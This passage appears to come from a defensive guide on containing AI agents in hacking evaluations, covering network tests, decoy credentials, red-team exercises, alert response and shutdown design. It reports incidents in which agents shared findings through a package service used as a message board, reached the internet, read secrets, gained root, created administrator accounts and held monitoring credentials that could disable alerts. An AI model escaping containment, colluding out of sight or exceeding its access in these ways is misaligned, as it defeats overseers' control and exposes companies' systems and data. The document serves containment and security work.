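Yan and colleagues use a check like step 2 for Sandman's coding tasks. Before training, they confirm that a known solution passes each task's tests and that an empty one fails. They rejected two tasks because the empty solution passed.

To avoid disturbing the production database, the job can direct most connection attempts to a small program in the same segment that only records them. But the firewall may treat the two addresses differently, so the job should also open a connection to the database itself and close it without logging in.

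Some prohibited transitions start from another system that an agent has taken over, such as the mirror. Staff test these by running the same job from that system, because a test from the workspace doesn't show what an agent could reach from there.

The job should run after every change to the firewall, routes, workspace image, network plugin or permissions, and also on a schedule, because some changes happen outside the company. Irregular notes that someone can register a domain matching a fictional company long after the test was designed, and recommends checking again before each run. Its evaluations usually have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours, and staff in a hurry are likely to skip manual checks, which is a good reason to automate them.

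### Decoy credentials and attack exercises

A decoy credential looks like a real key or password but gives access to nothing. Staff place decoys where agents might look, such as a workspace's files, a secret store or a build configuration, and any attempt to use one raises an alert. Nobody needs the decoy for legitimate work, so false alarms should be rare.

Decoy credentials could catch agents like those in July, which routinely tested the credentials they found. OpenAI plans to add deception-based tripwires to its research network. A decoy detects an agent only after it has read something it shouldn't have, and an agent that uses a real key first may never touch the decoy. The system that recognises the decoy must give it no permissions, or an agent could use it to gain access.

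In a red-team exercise, specialists attack the company's systems with the owners' permission. To test the separation, they should start with control of one workspace and its normal credential, without having to hijack the agent first. They then attempt specific kinds of prohibited access, such as reading a test record in the production database. A second exercise can start from the package mirror.

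AI agents can do part of the testing. OpenAI is moving toward continuous red-teaming by its own models, which makes sense because a yearly exercise cannot keep up with a network that changes daily. But the testing agents need containment too, since Irregular's tests were also authorised exercises. The network has to enforce the limits of the exercise, and someone must be ready to stop it.

The most dangerous exercises should be run on a copy of the network with no outbound access. A copy can differ from the original, so the automated connection attempts should still run on the real network. On either network, the company should measure its response, including how long it takes to notice the attack and then to cut the attackers' last connection.

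### What zero successful attacks can show

Suppose a red team runs *n* trials and none succeeds. If each trial has the same probability *p* of success and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no success is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher value would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

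*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

| Trials with no success | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the result, not an estimate of the actual rate. It still matters when a company runs many agents, because a 1% success rate remains possible after 300 clean trials. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used the July message board, each made one attempt at that rate, around 12 would succeed.

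An adaptive agent breaks both assumptions behind the formula. Its chance of success can rise between attempts because it learns from failures. If agents share what they find, their attempts are also not independent, since one success can lead to hundreds more. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package service failed, but less than two days later agents got out through a different flaw. Even under the formula's assumptions, three failures would have been consistent with a success rate of 63%.

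The bound also applies only to attackers like those in the test. A newer model, a larger computing budget or a longer run calls for new trials. Repeating an identical connection attempt 1,000 times doesn't count as 1,000 trials, because a working firewall treats each attempt the same way, so testing 20 different routes once each provides more evidence.

Testing directly for a connection that should not exist is far more informative than watching agents. Anthropic found intrusions in 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, reviewers would have to check about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one, but a single connection attempt from an affected machine would have revealed the open path.

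### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' activity several times before the company understood what was happening:

| Alert | What OpenAI detected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of systems inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Trouble with the package service, which had failed the night before | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
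| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Unusual identity requests linked to the package service | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |

By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access about a month earlier. But during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

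The alert came 11 days before agents reached the internet through the rebuilt package service, which was enough time to investigate properly, though stopping the run in June would not have closed the route through the service. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first move to stop the runs. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets, gained root on a host machine and created an administrator account.

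When the system that monitors its models' reasoning raises an alert, OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If responders had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

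AISI, by contrast, detected its agents' activity late but contained it quickly. The evaluation began on 25 July, and AISI detected the activity only on 28 July, through unusual data transfers. It then contained the activity within about an hour. A company should therefore measure time to detection and time to action separately, because improving one does little to improve the other.

Pausing on every uncertain alert disrupts hacking tests, where normal behaviour looks like an attack. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate activity. Network alerts avoid much of this difficulty. If a test should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a reason to stop the test, whatever the agent was trying to do.

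### The order of containment

Once a company decides to act, the order of the steps affects how much an agent can still do:

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the runs | Agents can undo any later step while they are active | Programs and accounts they created |
| 2. Cut outbound access | Those programs may still receive commands or send out data | Copies of credentials already outside |
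| 3. Revoke credentials | Outsiders, or agents elsewhere, may use the copies | Altered files in shared services |
| 4. Isolate shared services | Other workloads may pick up the altered files | Compromised machines |
| 5. Preserve evidence | Rebuilding destroys it | The same machines, now copied |
| 6. Rebuild | Nobody can be sure of finding every change | Any flaw or path in the original design |

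**Stopping the runs** requires a complete list of them. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the intrusion by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Responders should pause machines instead of deleting them, because deleting a machine destroys the contents of its memory.

**Cutting outbound access** should include closing connections that are already open, because changing a firewall rule may not close them. OpenAI blocked all outbound access from its research workloads on 20 July, the day after it began stopping the runs. Preparing and testing an emergency rule in advance would shorten such a delay.

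**Revoking credentials** has to include the keys that sign tokens, or agents can make themselves administrators again, as they did on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Revoking other companies' credentials is just as urgent, but only those companies can do it, so responders need to tell them immediately.

**Isolating shared services** interrupts other people's work, so responders are tempted to delay it. The decision is much easier when agent workspaces and production use separate services, as in the reference layout, because production keeps running while the agents' services are isolated.

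**Preserving evidence** should begin as soon as the runs stop, although copying every disk may take hours. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from the agents' outside storage account, and the inquiry that followed connected the two companies' investigations. Logs and disk copies belong in an account that neither the agents nor the compromised cluster can alter.

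Rebuilding should use trusted originals, not backups made after the first sign of compromise. OpenAI replaced the software on machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. Before work resumes, the automated connection tests and an attack exercise should run on the new system. The July rebuild of the package service showed that they should cover the path the agents used as well as the flaw.

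### Why the stop mechanism needs its own network and identity

An agent with full control of a cluster may be able to delete the account that responders use to stop it, or start new runs as fast as responders end the old ones. OpenAI's agents had this level of control on 19 July. They also held credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Such credentials could let an agent switch off the alerts if they carried enough permissions.

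The stop mechanism should therefore run in a separate cloud account, with an identity that no workload can use and credentials kept outside the company's ordinary secret store. It also needs its own network connection. Otherwise, responders who cut off the compromised network in step 2 could lose control of the machines there.

The tool that contains a breach can have narrow permissions. It has to pause machines, apply a firewall rule that blocks all traffic and refuse requests to the language model, but it doesn't need to read data, create machines or delete anything. An attacker who stole its credentials could cause an outage but could not reach the database.

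Refusing requests to the model is the quickest way to stop many agents at once, because an agent cannot choose its next step without the model. It works even if responders don't know which machines the agents have reached. Programs that the agents left behind, like the one on Hugging Face's workers, will keep running, so responders still have to pause the machines and block their traffic.

For the riskiest tests, runs can be set to stop by default. Each run gets permission to continue for a few minutes at a time, and the cloud provider's controls pause its machine if the stop service does not renew that permission. An agent that cuts off the stop service therefore causes its own machine to be paused. A fault in the service also halts every run, which is acceptable for a hacking test but not for an agent that keeps a shop's website working.

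OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. An organization can test such a tool by giving a red team administrator rights over a copy of the cluster and telling the team to keep its programs running while responders try to shut them down.
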